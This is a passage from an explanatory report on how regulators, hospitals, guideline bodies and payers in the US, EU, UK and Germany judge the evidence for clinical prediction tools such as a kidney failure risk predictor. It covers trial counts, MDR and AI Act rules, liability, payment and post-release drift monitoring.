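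A doctor also can't use the results to work out who needs chemotherapy. Among high-risk patients, the ten-year risk of metastasis was 17.0% for those who received chemotherapy and 12.4% for those who received only endocrine therapy. Chemotherapy probably didn't cause the difference. Doctors presumably gave it to patients whose cancers looked more dangerous. The same kind of confounding made blood pressure drugs appear harmful in PREDICT.

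### What the FDA counted as a benefit

The FDA did not require the makers of KidneyIntelX.dkd, ArteraAI Prostate or BrainSee to show that patients did better when their doctors used the product. It concluded that KidneyIntelX.dkd "may be useful" for finding patients who could benefit from closer monitoring or treatment, and that ArteraAI Prostate "may help" to reduce under- and overtreatment. For BrainSee, the benefit it counted was help with predicting dementia.

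The FDA weighs a device's probable benefits against its probable risks, so it can accept modest evidence of benefit if the risks are small. It judged the risks of KidneyIntelX.dkd to be small because patients with falsely low results would still receive standard care, and those with falsely high results would receive somewhat more intensive care, which the FDA considered fairly safe.

This reasoning assumes that doctors will do more for patients with a high result and no less for patients with a low one. Doctors may well do this in kidney disease, but Renalytix did not have to check. The assumption is weaker for the prostate product, because reducing overtreatment means some men with a low result will go without surgery or radiotherapy. The retrospective study could not show how those men would fare.

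Requiring proof of better outcomes would have been demanding, since an outcome trial for ArteraAI Prostate might last ten years. But a shorter trial could have shown whether doctors changed their treatment decisions, and for which patients.

### How many AI devices have evidence from trials

The case studies are a small and unusual sample, because De Novo products are rare and the FDA examines them closely. Windecker and colleagues looked for clinical evidence in the public documents on all 903 devices in the FDA's list. They found a report of a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), a statement that there had been no such study for 218 (24%), and neither for the other 180.

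Even where a study existed, readers could often learn little about it:

| Study design | Devices |
|---|---|
| Retrospective | 193 |
| Prospective, not randomized | 41 |
| Randomized | 12 |
| Not stated | 259 |

Only 145 of the 505 devices had results broken down by sex, and 117 by age. The AUC was available for 82. Companies may have given the FDA more than appears in the public documents, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device has only those documents unless the company agrees to share the rest.

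Abulibdeh and colleagues applied a stricter standard in their census of 1,357 AI devices authorized by December 5, 2025, by looking for trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register. They found trials for only 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve devices had results on the register, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centred, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. For 28 of the 34, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate. Most of the trials were small, with 25 enrolling no more than 500 people.

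These counts are probably too low. The researchers found registered trials by following links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, some of which they could not open in full. The summaries would usually not link to trials that began after the FDA's decision or that independent researchers ran without the company. The researchers also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, but that search was automated and relied on device names and a short list of outcome terms.

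Abulibdeh and colleagues appear to have missed the MASAI trial. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with the help of AI or by two radiologists, the standard method. The software, Transpara, has FDA clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the trial in their introduction, but their table of trial characteristics lists none conducted in a single country outside the United States. One trial's location is unknown, so they could conceivably have counted MASAI there. Including it might not change the figure of three, because the Swedish researchers describe it as a study of screening accuracy.

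Windecker and colleagues' figures also suggest an undercount. They found 53 devices with a prospective or randomized study in a list about two-thirds as long. Some of those studies may never have been registered, which would explain part of the difference. Conversely, four of the 34 studies in the census were retrospective, although the abstract describes them all as prospective.

The census has no comparison group of ordinary devices, so it cannot show whether AI devices are worse tested than others, as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not separate devices by risk or by how independently they operate. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, and some radiology software only sharpens images or measures organs. Few people would expect a trial with deaths as the outcome for software like that. The case for such a trial is much stronger for a predictor that influences who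 receives treatment, but neither review reports separate figures for predictors.

Even if the researchers had missed nine out of every ten devices with patient-centred trials, the true number would be only 30, or about 2% of the total.

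## What the European Union and the United Kingdom require

The maker of the kidney tool can probably sell it in the United States without applying to the FDA, but would need a certificate before selling it in the European Union. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied there since May 2021, counts prediction and prognosis as medical purposes and has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review.

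### Rule 11 and the kidney tool

The MDR divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11 covers software. If doctors use the software's output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, its class depends on the harm those decisions could do:

| Possible result of a decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
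| Anything less serious | IIa |

Software that monitors processes in the body is in class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in class I. Few predictors can be in class I, because doctors use predictions to make decisions.

Read literally, Rule 11 could put the kidney tool in class III, because a falsely low score may delay a referral and the patient may permanently lose kidney function. But guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national regulators chaired by the European Commission, links the rule to IMDRF's risk grid. It puts software that drives the management of a serious condition in class IIa, or in class IIb if the condition is critical. The kidney tool would therefore be in class IIa, and a version for timing transplant preparation might be in class IIb. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços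 and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 academic papers on these rules, lists Rule 11 among the MDR's ambiguities.

Because the kidney tool relies mainly on blood and urine results, it could instead fall under the related regulation for laboratory diagnostics, which has its own classes, A to D. It would probably be in class B or C, and an outside certifier would still have to assess it.

A hospital that builds its own predictor can avoid outside certification under the MDR if it uses the software only for its own patients and can explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet their needs. The software must still meet the regulation's basic safety and performance requirements. US guidance has no comparable provision for models that hospitals build themselves.

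### The clinical evaluation

The maker of any device must carry out a clinical evaluation. The maker plans what it needs to show, collects favourable and unfavourable data, judges their quality, and sets out its conclusions in a report that it keeps up to date. For software, European guidance uses nearly the same three parts as IMDRF: valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance.

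The EU definition of clinical performance seems stricter than IMDRF's because it requires the device to achieve its intended purpose, "thereby leading to a clinical benefit for patients". However, the MDR's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis and a positive effect on how doctors manage patients. The kidney tool's maker could therefore claim a clinical benefit by arguing that accurate risk estimates help doctors decide whom to refer, without showing that fewer people end up on dialysis.

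A clinical investigation is a study in people that tests a device's safety or performance. The MDR normally requires one for implants and class III devices. For a class IIa or IIb device, the maker can rely on existing clinical data, including studies of past patients' records, if it can justify why the data are sufficient. The kidney tool's class therefore largely determines whether its maker needs a new study. A clinical investigation does not have to be randomized or have a control group, whereas EU medicines rules call for controlled trials.

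### What notified bodies check

Notified bodies are organizations, usually private companies, that national authorities appoint to certify devices. They audit the maker's quality system and review its technical documents, including the clinical evaluation. They review these documents for every class III device, but only for a sample of a company's class IIa devices. If satisfied, they issue the certificate the maker needs to put a CE mark on the product.

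Device makers choose and pay their notified bodies. Several of the papers that Semedo and colleagues reviewed argue that competing for customers conflicts with protecting the public. They also report that too few notified bodies can assess AI, and that some are more rigorous than others.

Outsiders can learn little about the evidence behind these tools. Eudamed, the EU's device database, gives the main results of clinical evaluations only for implants and class III devices, and manufacturers do not have to state in it that a product contains AI. A hospital considering a class IIa prediction tool may therefore find nothing like the FDA's published review of KidneyIntelX.dkd.

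Notified bodies also have few written standards to apply. The MDR does not mention AI or explain how to study it. Companies can show that they meet EU law by following harmonized technical standards, but Semedo and colleagues found none for AI medical devices. The rules do not specify how large or how good a dataset must be. One notified body could therefore accept a single-biobank study like Renalytix's while another asked for a second study, without either breaking a written rule. Some companies use FDA guidance to fill these gaps.

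According to the review, most studies of AI devices are retrospective, and developers often test their models on data similar to the training data. The review lists 261 challenges but only 113 recommendations. Its rankings reflect how often academic papers raise a problem, which may differ from how much harm the problem causes. The review also excluded non-academic literature, so the views of manufacturers and notified bodies may be underrepresented.

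### Matching the evidence to the risk

An EU-funded project called CORE-MD has proposed a way to decide how much evidence an AI device needs before sale. Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation* (2025), give each device between 4 and 12 points:

| Item | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between output and condition | Strong, with easy oversight | Moderate, with difficult oversight | Weak, with no oversight |
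| Testing | Broad external validation | Narrow external validation | Internal validation only |
| Patient's condition | Non-serious | Serious | Critical |
| Role of the output | Informs | Drives | Diagnoses or treats |

The last two items form a clinical score. Rademakers and colleagues advise extensive clinical evaluation before approval if that score is 5 or more, or if it is 6 or more with the points for testing added. Other devices could reach the market with less evidence, and their makers would collect more afterwards.

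The kidney tool has a clinical score of 4, with two points for addressing a serious condition and two for driving clinical management. If its maker has tested it at many different sites, testing adds one point, and the total of 5 allows the lighter route. If the test patients came from sites much like those that supplied the training data, testing adds two points, and the total of 6 means the tool needs extensive evaluation.

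The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules on the lung transplant predictor. Yet the tool would score at least 5 on the clinical items alone, with three points for a critical condition and at least two for its role. Rademakers and colleagues would want extensive evaluation before anyone used it.

Rademakers and colleagues also give less weight to a doctor's review than US law does. They do not think that planning for a person to check the output is enough to make a tool low-risk, because there is not yet a reliable way to help users recognize bad advice.

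They say that prospective studies will always be necessary at some stage, and that a device must show clinical benefit before its maker can sell it without restrictions. A device with the maximum score would probably need a randomized trial. For devices with lower scores, proof of benefit can come after an initial, conditional approval.

A weakness of the score when applied to predictors is that the kidney tool gets the same points whether a clinic uses it to refer more patients or to discharge low-risk ones, which is more dangerous. Rademakers and colleagues partly address this by advising makers to score the most critical use a tool might have in practice.

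The project surveyed 33 clinical experts in its first round and 26 in its second, and 80% supported using a score. The proposal has no official status, and its developers say researchers still need to test whether it works.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has extra requirements for high-risk systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) describe this condition as a way to avoid burdening low-risk products. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* notes that self-certified class I devices are not high-risk, so the kidney tool would be high-risk in class IIa but not in class I.

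The maker of a high-risk predictor would have four main technical duties:

- **Data governance:** The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the intended patients, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The maker must also check them for bias.
- **Human oversight:** Doctors must be able to understand the tool's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override a score.
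- **Logging:** The software must automatically record events, so that people can later trace what went wrong.
- **Accuracy:** The tool must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the instructions must state how accurate it is.

The law sets no minimum AUC and does not require a trial of patient outcomes, but its data requirement is more specific than anything in the MDR. A company that trained the kidney tool on one ethnic group would have to consider whether its data represented the patients it planned to serve.

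The AI Act also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs, but only for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. The developers in the ECMO example retrained the model themselves, so this provision might not apply.

The maker can put the evidence for both laws in one set of technical documents, and the notified body that assesses the device also checks the AI Act requirements. Some duplication remains. Semedo and colleagues report that the two laws take different approaches to managing risk and to surveillance after sale.

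### Two reforms and their dates

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, and the EU adopted the delay in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the regulation took effect on July 27. The duties for AI in medical devices will now apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. A predictor on sale by then will generally be exempt until its maker significantly changes the design.

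The new law also lets the European Commission limit AI Act duties where device law already has similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

The European Commission published a separate plan to revise the MDR in December 2025, but it has not become law. The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the plan on December 3, 2026, and largely kept the original text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a Council of the EU (2026) progress report, and must then agree on a final text with the Council, which represents national governments. Until then, the current version of Rule 11 applies.

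The original proposal would change Rule 11 to follow IMDRF's categories more closely. A European Commission official told RAPS that one aim was to avoid putting software in a high class when it has little effect on patients. COCIR, a medical technology trade association, objects in its position paper *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that terms such as "inform" and "drive" are too open to interpretation. The kidney tool's class could depend on those words, because a doctor might treat its score either as background information or as a reason to refer the patient.

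If the change moved a predictor into class I, the predictor would no longer need a notified body. It would then also stop being high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's checks on high-risk systems would no longer apply to it.

LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the proposal would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI would then no longer apply to devices directly, and the EU would have to write any such requirements into device law. CPME's *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) quotes the European Commission's reason for the change, which is that applying both laws could create overlapping requirements and "stifle innovation".

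The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned on the day of the committee vote that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies and would lose work if fewer devices needed certificates, but the loss of outside review is a real drawback of the plan.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow the EU directives that the MDR replaced. Northern Ireland applies the EU's newer rules. Under Great Britain's rules, much of the software that calculates a risk from existing test results is in class I, and the kidney tool would probably be too. The maker would write the clinical evaluation itself, declare that the product meets the requirements, and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates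 both medicines and devices. No outside body would have to review the evidence before sale.

In 2022 the UK government said it planned to align software classes with IMDRF's categories, which would put more products under outside review. But manufacturers still self-declare many AI products as class I, which leaves regulators and hospitals with a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

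A product's use can also change until its original class no longer fits. The MHRA examined this problem in its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work through difficult questions about real products under supervision. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop on how new functions, links to other systems and everyday use can change a device's scope and class. One of the products was TORTUS, a self-declared class I device that uses a language model to process what doctors and patients say during appointments. Participants also tested ways to control off-label use, meaning use outside the stated purpose. A workshop cannot measure how often devices change scope or class in practice.

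The kidney tool's use could change in the same way. Its maker might register it as an aid to referral, and a hospital might later use it to decide which patients to discharge. The software would be the same, but the evidence for it would not match the new use.

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Its call for evidence received 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Of the respondents, 73% did not think the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. People chose whether to respond, so these figures may not reflect wider opinion.

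The National Commission published its recommendations on September 10, 2026, and the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarizes them. The main proposal is staged authorization, in which a new model would first be used in a limited number of places under close supervision. Its maker would have to show that it was safe and worked well there before receiving fuller authorization. The National Commission also wants continuous monitoring, a way for the public to look up safety information about particular devices, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. HTN reports that these powers would include fines, and that some class I products might need more than self-registration before use.

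Staged authorization would suit a sepsis alert better than the kidney tool. A few months of supervised use could show whether the alert overwhelms nurses but, like a silent trial, would be too short to check the kidney tool's five-year predictions. Without a comparison group, supervised use also could not show that patients benefit.

Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June that regulators had built their systems assuming long development times. He said this assumption fits medicines, but AI develops much faster. This is a good argument for letting makers update their software more easily, but a weaker one for approving a predictor on less evidence, since some predictors rarely change.

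The recommendations are not yet law. The government said it would respond to them separately.

### Could accuracy data from past patients be enough?

Suppose the kidney tool's maker has only a well-conducted retrospective study showing that its predictions were accurate. It could probably sell the tool in all three markets:

| Market | Probable status | Who checks the study before sale? | Could the study be enough? |
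|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | No outside body | Yes |
| European Union | Class IIa | A notified body | Probably, if the maker can justify it |
| Great Britain | Class I | No outside body | Yes |

The European answer is the least certain. A notified body could ask for a prospective study. If it read Rule 11 literally and put the tool in class III, the maker would normally need a clinical investigation. The American answer would probably not change even if the FDA enforced its rules, because the agency authorized both KidneyIntelX.dkd and BrainSee on data from past patients.

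## What hospitals, clinical societies and payers ask for

Once a predictor can legally be sold, a hospital still has to choose it and someone has to pay for it. Many doctors will also want to know whether a clinical guideline recommends it. In the United States and Great Britain, the kidney tool could probably go on sale without outside review, so hospitals, payers and guideline writers may be the first outsiders to examine its evidence.

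### Checks before a hospital switches a tool on

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies. The guidance advises hospitals to ask a vendor how it tested a tool for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will validate or tune the tool on a sample that resembles their own patients. It also advises that, before signing a contract, hospitals discuss who will monitor the tool.

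This advice applies whether or not the FDA regulates the tool. But it sets no minimum accuracy or sample size, and the two organizations state that they do not mean to validate the effectiveness of the tools themselves. A hospital that followed the guidance might check the kidney tool like this:

| Check | What staff would look at |
|---|---|
| Inputs | How many patients have a recent urine albumin result |
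| Workload | How many patients score above 5%, and how many specialist appointments are free |
| Accuracy | Predicted and observed kidney failures among the hospital's past patients |
| Bias | The same comparison by age, sex and ethnic group |
| Responsibility | Who receives the score, who acts on it and who reports errors |

If the Greater Manchester figures held in a hospital group with 10,000 similar patients, about 4,200 would have a score and about 400 would be above the threshold. Managers could easily compare that 400 with the capacity of their clinics. But only about 33 of the patients with scores would reach dialysis or a transplant in five to six years. Under the formula from Riley and colleagues, the hospital group would need about 12,800 patients with scores, and therefore about 30,000 kidney patients in all, to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about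 20%. A sepsis alert is much easier to check locally, because sepsis is far more common and appears much sooner.

Duke University's health system in North Carolina published a more demanding procedure in 2022. Staff register each algorithm with an oversight committee, which reviews the evidence at checkpoints between four phases: development, a silent trial, a limited live evaluation and general use. In the live evaluation, the team has to examine what happens when clinicians act on the output, but it doesn't have to run a randomized trial. The committee was already managing 52 models.

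Few hospitals have Duke's resources. Legal scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that small hospitals tend to buy ready-made products and trust the vendor. They cite a survey in which 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy locally and 44% had checked for bias.

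Palmieri and colleagues also question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work. They argue that hospitals do not test every doctor's competence from scratch because state licensing agencies have already done so. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics worry that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench the dominant vendors. A central laboratory could check the kidney tool's calibration better than one small hospital could, but it could not choose every hospital's threshold, as the very different thresholds for Epic's second sepsis model show.

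### A certificate for the hospital

In June 2026 the Joint Commission began certifying organizations that use AI responsibly. The programme is voluntary and does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. CHAI developed detailed playbooks with more than 100 healthcare organizations and published them to accompany the programme. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists their contents.

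The Joint Commission deliberately kept the requirements loose. Its digital chief, William Walders, told Healthcare Dive that the commission had considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI committee, but dropped the idea because the chief operating officer of a small hospital may also handle maintenance. Hospitals must keep some form of register of their AI products, but they decide which ones need review. Walders thought a CT scanner would probably need it, but not a washing machine.

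Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. Patients can infer from this that the network has a process for assessing and monitoring its tools, but not that any particular tool predicts well or improves care. The American College of Radiology is starting a similar programme for radiology facilities, with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026).

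Neither the guidance nor the certificate is a condition of ordinary Joint Commission accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. Palmieri and colleagues expect the guidance to matter mainly in court. Judges ask whether a hospital took reasonable care, and advice from a respected body can help define what is reasonable. A doctor facing a lawsuit could cite the guidance to argue that checking the tool was the hospital's job.

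### Who answers for a wrong score

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, addressed both evidence and liability in 2026. The AMA announced that delegates at its June meeting had voted to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evaluating and validating decision-support tools. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA's science council acknowledged in a report that AI's long-term effect on patient outcomes was undetermined.

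The delegates were more specific about software that works with some autonomy, which they said must have transparent, auditable data on its safety and efficacy. They were strictest about the tools that insurers use to refuse payment, and want these audited at least once a year and after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines. The June policies set no audit timetable for the predictors that doctors use, although a wrong score can also leave a patient without treatment.

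In the autumn, the AMA published an issue brief on liability that assigns distinct responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organizations that deploy AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The brief also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make one party bear the cost of claims against another (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

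In November the AMA called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that it also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' performance and limitations. The AMA thinks a hospital or insurer that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for its harmful errors.

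The policy would benefit the AMA's members, but the AMA makes a fair point that a doctor may have no way of knowing that a recommendation came from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. If doctors can check as little as the AMA says, the US exemption for software that lets doctors review the basis for its recommendations is harder to defend.

Current contracts can leave doctors exposed to liability. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Hospitals generally want vendors to be responsible for monitoring. If a company had to insure itself against errors, its insurer might require better evidence than the FDA did. But liability usually follows an injury, so it would do little about a tool that is merely ineffective.

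### How the kidney equation earned its recommendation

A clinical guideline can make a predictor part of normal care without any new authorization. KDIGO's 2024 guideline recommends that doctors use an externally validated equation, such as the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, to estimate the risk of kidney failure in people with moderate to severe kidney disease. It grades this recommendation 1A, meaning a strong recommendation (1) based on high-certainty evidence (A).

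SGLT2 inhibitors have the same grade for people with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease, but their grade is based on large randomized trials that counted kidney failures and deaths, while the equation's is based on validation studies, chiefly a 2016 analysis of 721,357 people in 31 cohorts. The equation's A therefore reflects confidence that it predicts kidney failure, and gives little indication of whether patients are better off when doctors use it.

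KDIGO gives its advice on acting on the score, including its thresholds for referral and dialysis planning, in separate statements called practice points. These rest on the panel's judgement and have no evidence grade. KDIGO did not require a trial showing that referring patients at 5% leads to fewer kidney failures than referring them at 10%. Kidney CHAMP, published the same year, found no clear benefit from a programme that selected most of its patients with the equation.

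The panel's position is still reasonable. Family doctors need some rule for deciding whom to refer, and England's older rule, referral at a filtration rate below 30, had not been tested in an outcome trial either. Replacing a crude predictor with a better one is a smaller change than adding a new treatment. The case would be weaker if the test were expensive and proprietary, or if doctors used a low score to discharge patients.

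### NICE and conditional recommendations

NICE, which recommends the kidney equation to English family doctors, also evaluates technologies for the National Health Service (NHS). Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*, published in 2018 and revised in 2022 to cover AI better, contains 21 standards, ranging from a tool's design to its cost. The kidney tool would be in the highest of the framework's three tiers, tier C, which includes software that informs or drives clinical decisions.

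Under NICE's framework, companies with tier C products should compare them with current care, provide evidence for the benefits they claim, and show that those benefits are achievable in practice. This is closer to clinical utility than anything the maker of a class I device must show in Great Britain. If a company claimed that its predictor reduced unnecessary referrals, NICE would expect evidence of that reduction, even if the company called the claim "aspirational". However, the framework does not require a randomized trial, and it is voluntary, so an NHS hospital can buy a product that does not meet it.

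NICE can also recommend a promising technology on condition that its users collect more evidence. In January 2025 it allowed urgent care departments to use four AI products that help find fractures on X-rays while researchers filled gaps in the evidence. In 2023, however, it advised that AI for finding suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays should remain in research. Conditional use suits a fracture detector because later scans and examinations soon show what the software missed. Conditional use of the kidney tool would have the same drawbacks as the staged authorization proposed in Britain.

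PredictSURE IBD, a blood test for people newly diagnosed with Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the gut), shows why a payer might insist on a trial. The test is meant to identify patients who will have a severe course, so that doctors can give them stronger drugs early. In 2022, NICE declined to recommend it for routine use and asked for more research. The PROFILE trial then tested it in 386 newly diagnosed patients in the UK. Researchers ran the test on all of them and randomly assigned them to either strong treatment at once or the usual approach of adding drugs in steps.

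In the trial's 2024 results, about 79% of patients who had strong treatment immediately stayed in remission for almost a year without further steroids or surgery, compared with 15% of the others. The benefit did not differ significantly between patients with high and low scores, so the test did not help doctors decide whom to treat. If the NHS had adopted the test because it predicted severe disease, doctors might have withheld early treatment from low-risk patients who would have benefited from it.

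### Germany's proof of a positive care effect

German law ties payment for digital health applications to evidence of benefit. Since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe applications listed in an official directory, and statutory insurers, which cover about nine in ten people, must pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices decides which applications to list. For a permanent listing, the maker must prove a *positive care effect* in a comparative study, normally conducted in Germany.

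The effect can be a medical benefit, such as a shorter illness or better quality of life, or an improvement in how care works for the patient, such as following treatment more reliably. The law accepts some retrospective comparisons, but most makers have run randomized trials. For class IIb applications, which became eligible in 2024, the maker must show a medical benefit in a prospective study.

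A maker without enough evidence can ask for a provisional listing, usually for a year, and run its study while insurers pay for the product. By the end of 2024 the directory had admitted nearly 70 applications. Only about one in five had proved a benefit by the time of admission. Most of the others were listed provisionally, and some of these later became permanent while others left the directory. Insurers object to paying for products that may turn out not to work, often at the maker's own price in the first year.

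The kidney tool could not use this route because software that only a doctor uses does not qualify. Patients must use a listed application themselves, alone or with a clinician. Many of the listed products deliver treatment, for instance for insomnia or depression. Germany therefore asks for drug-like evidence mainly from software that resembles a drug, and leaves risk calculators for doctors to device law.

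### Medicare's patchwork

Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, covers services that are "reasonable and necessary" and has no single rule for AI. It generally pays hospitals a fixed amount per stay, based mainly on the diagnosis, so a hospital that buys a deterioration alert normally has to pay for it out of that amount.

Medicare can add a temporary payment for a costly new technology. The maker usually has to show a substantial clinical improvement over existing care, but Medicare waives this requirement for devices in the FDA's Breakthrough programme, which is meant to speed up promising products. In 2020, a Viz.ai product that checks brain scans for signs of stroke and alerts specialists became the first AI software to receive the payment. Medicare set the maximum at $1,040 per patient.

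Outside hospital stays, payment depends on billing codes and often on regional contractors, which decide what Medicare covers in their areas. One contractor agreed to cover KidneyIntelX.dkd from August 2024 at $950 per test. It did not require a randomized trial showing that the test prevents kidney failure, so a predictor's maker can obtain Medicare payment with much less evidence than a German maker needs for a sleep app.

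Medicare is also trying to pay for results. Its ACCESS model, announced in December 2025 with a planned start in July 2026, pays organizations to use technology to manage chronic conditions, including diabetes and kidney disease. Full payment depends on patients meeting targets such as controlled blood pressure. An organization can use any predictor it likes but loses money if its overall programme fails. This is a useful incentive, although better blood pressure across the programme would not show whether the predictor had contributed.

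### Tools that no payer examines

NICE's decision on the Crohn's test and the German directory are the clearest cases of a body concerned with payment asking for evidence of benefit that device regulators do not generally require. But payers examine a product only when someone asks them to pay for it separately. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model within record software they already used, so no insurer had to decide whether to cover it. A hospital's purchasing committee also has little reason to demand a trial of a feature that costs nothing extra.

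Payers don't review the Kidney Failure Risk Equation either, but for a different reason. The formula is free to use, so health services can adopt it without a purchasing decision, and no company can expect to earn back the cost of an outcome trial. Guideline panels had the most influence over its adoption, and they accepted evidence of accuracy.

Payers also care about cost. A predictor that let a clinic discharge its low-risk patients would save money within months, but any extra kidney failures might take years to appear. An insurer could therefore want the tool long before anyone knew whether it was safe.

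## Monitoring and updating a predictor in use

Payers, hospitals and guideline panels mostly judge a predictor on evidence gathered before its release. After release, patients, records and treatments keep changing, so the predictor may become less accurate. Researchers use the term "drift" for a change in a model's performance over time.

### How a predictor goes out of date

One cause is a change in the patients. A hospital that opens a diabetes clinic will start using its kidney tool on people who may differ from those in the training data.

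Laboratories and hospitals can also change how they measure or record a predictor's inputs, which can alter its predictions even when patients' health is the same. In 2021 a US task force of kidney specialists recommended a new equation for estimating filtration rate that leaves out race. When a laboratory adopts it, the estimates fall for Black patients and rise slightly for other patients, and the kidney tool's predictions shift as a result. Similarly, the predictions of a model that uses diagnosis codes can shift when a hospital starts coding heart failure more thoroughly.

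New treatments can make old predictions too high. Suppose the kidney tool's developers used records from before doctors commonly prescribed SGLT2 inhibitors, and the drugs lower the rate of kidney failure by 38%. For a patient taking one, a predicted five-year risk of 10% should now be about 6%. Similarly, EuroSCORE, a 1999 model that predicts death after heart surgery, predicted too many deaths once surgery became safer, and its developers released a new version in 2011.

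A new disease definition, like the one for sepsis in 2016, changes which predictions count as correct. The Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis model is weak evidence of drift, although Fosset and colleagues cite the model as a clear case of it. The study measured the model's accuracy over a single period of less than a year, so the model may never have worked well at Michigan.

Outcomes for a five-year predictor also arrive too late to serve as a warning. If the kidney tool drifts in 2027, complete outcomes for that year's patients will not be available until 2032. Staff could compare predicted and observed kidney failures after one year, but there would be few cases. In the hospital group with 10,000 kidney patients described earlier, about six patients with scores would reach dialysis or a transplant each year. If the tool had predicted nine, staff could not tell whether it was overestimating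 risk, because even if the prediction were accurate, chance alone would produce six or fewer cases about one year in five.

### Three kinds of monitoring

Fosset and colleagues distinguish three activities that hospitals often treat as one. Performance monitoring tracks the model's calibration and discrimination, changes in its inputs, the number of alerts, differences between patient groups, and whether staff use the model as planned. Clinical impact monitoring tracks patients' outcomes, such as deaths and length of stay. Scientific evidence generation uses trials or other causal methods to find out whether the tool caused those outcomes.

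Each type of monitoring can miss what another would find. A hospital might see kidney failures fall by a tenth after adopting a kidney prediction tool, but new drugs could have caused the same fall. Clinical impact monitoring has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the tool's effect from that of the drugs. A tool can also lose accuracy without becoming less beneficial, because experienced clinicians may learn to override the predictions that have become unreliable.

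For the kidney tool, the measures that give the earliest warnings are also the furthest from patients' health:

| What staff track | What a change could reveal | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unusual test results | A laboratory change or software fault | Days |
| Share of patients above the 5% threshold | Different patients or different inputs | Weeks |
| Share of flagged patients whom doctors refer | Doctors ignoring scores, or a lack of appointments | Months |
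| Predicted and observed kidney failures | Poor calibration | Up to five years |
| Kidney failures and deaths in all patients | Better or worse outcomes, from any cause | Years |

A hospital that tracked only the first three rows would know that the software was running and that doctors were using it, but not whether the predicted risks were still accurate.

### When falling accuracy is good news

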